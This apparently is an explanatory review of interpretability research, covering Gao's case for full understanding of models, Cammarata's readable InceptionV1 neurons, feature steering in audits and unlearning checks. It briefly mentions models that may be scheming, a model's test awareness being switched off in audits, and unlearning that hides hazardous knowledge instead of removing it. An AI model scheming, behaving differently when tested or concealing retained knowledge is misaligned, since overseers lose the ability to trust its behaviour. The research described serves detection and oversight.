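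In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, written in a personal capacity, Leo Gao, who led the work on GPT-4's SAEs, defends the older goal of full understanding. Gao compares practical methods to finding a software fault by printing a few values at a time, where each experiment gives a little information and the results can mislead. Gao likens full understanding to a debugger, which lets a programmer inspect the running program and can expose several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects full understanding to help most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as when a model may be scheming.

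Gao's second argument is about future models. People sometimes fix software by changing settings that sound relevant until the fault disappears, but they can't tell when the fix will stop working. That is a fair criticism of an intervention that researchers have tested only on familiar prompts. Someone who knows why an intervention works has a better chance of predicting which changes to the model would break it.

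Gao also thinks progress toward the goal can be measured, though every existing technique scores zero on the strictest available measures. A 2022 explanation of a simple behaviour in GPT-2 involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Gao and others have since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they did this by training new, sparser models, and randomly chosen parts of those models are much harder to read. Gao's next target is a readable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's small model from 2018.

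A commenter replied that humans can't fully understand AI systems, because the systems absorb much of the world's detail and no person can hold it all in mind. The commenter argued that answering one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, because to be certain of an answer, a person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it, which again requires all the detail. The commenter still supported much of the research as one of several approaches.

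The reply is convincing about certainty, but explanations can be worth having even when they aren't certain. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises a different worry about giving up the larger goal. It argues that if researchers judge every method by whether it beats simpler ones on a practical task, the methods that survive will be those that do well on the task, even if they explain little.

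Cammarata's work on neurons has revived some hope of reading whole networks. Cammarata retrained the image classifier InceptionV1 with newer design features but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but Cammarata puts the share at 99 to 100% in the new version. An image classifier is far simpler than a leading language model, so this is limited evidence about Claude or GPT-6. OpenAI has nevertheless discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, where Cammarata works. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in this research.

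### Dials in released products

*Golden Gate Claude* let the public use a model with one feature turned up, but only as a one-day demonstration. In the audits, researchers turned off test awareness to see what the model would do without it, much as they had turned down a refusal feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku to find out why its accuracy had fallen. A company could be adjusting features in a product without announcing it, but prompts and training have done better in most direct comparisons, so the company would have little obvious reason to make feature adjustment its main method of control.

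Readable concepts can also guide training. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour in uninterrupted conversations also improved, though they had not trained it directly. After the training, words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the J-space during those conversations, and removing them largely undid the improvement. The training changed the model's weights permanently, and the researchers removed the words to test why it had worked.

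Developers can also use interpretability to check whether training has removed knowledge from a model. Unlearning methods train a model to forget hazardous knowledge, but the model may retain that knowledge even if it then fails questions on the subject. Shone and Dunlap examined the neurons of open models trained this way and found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.
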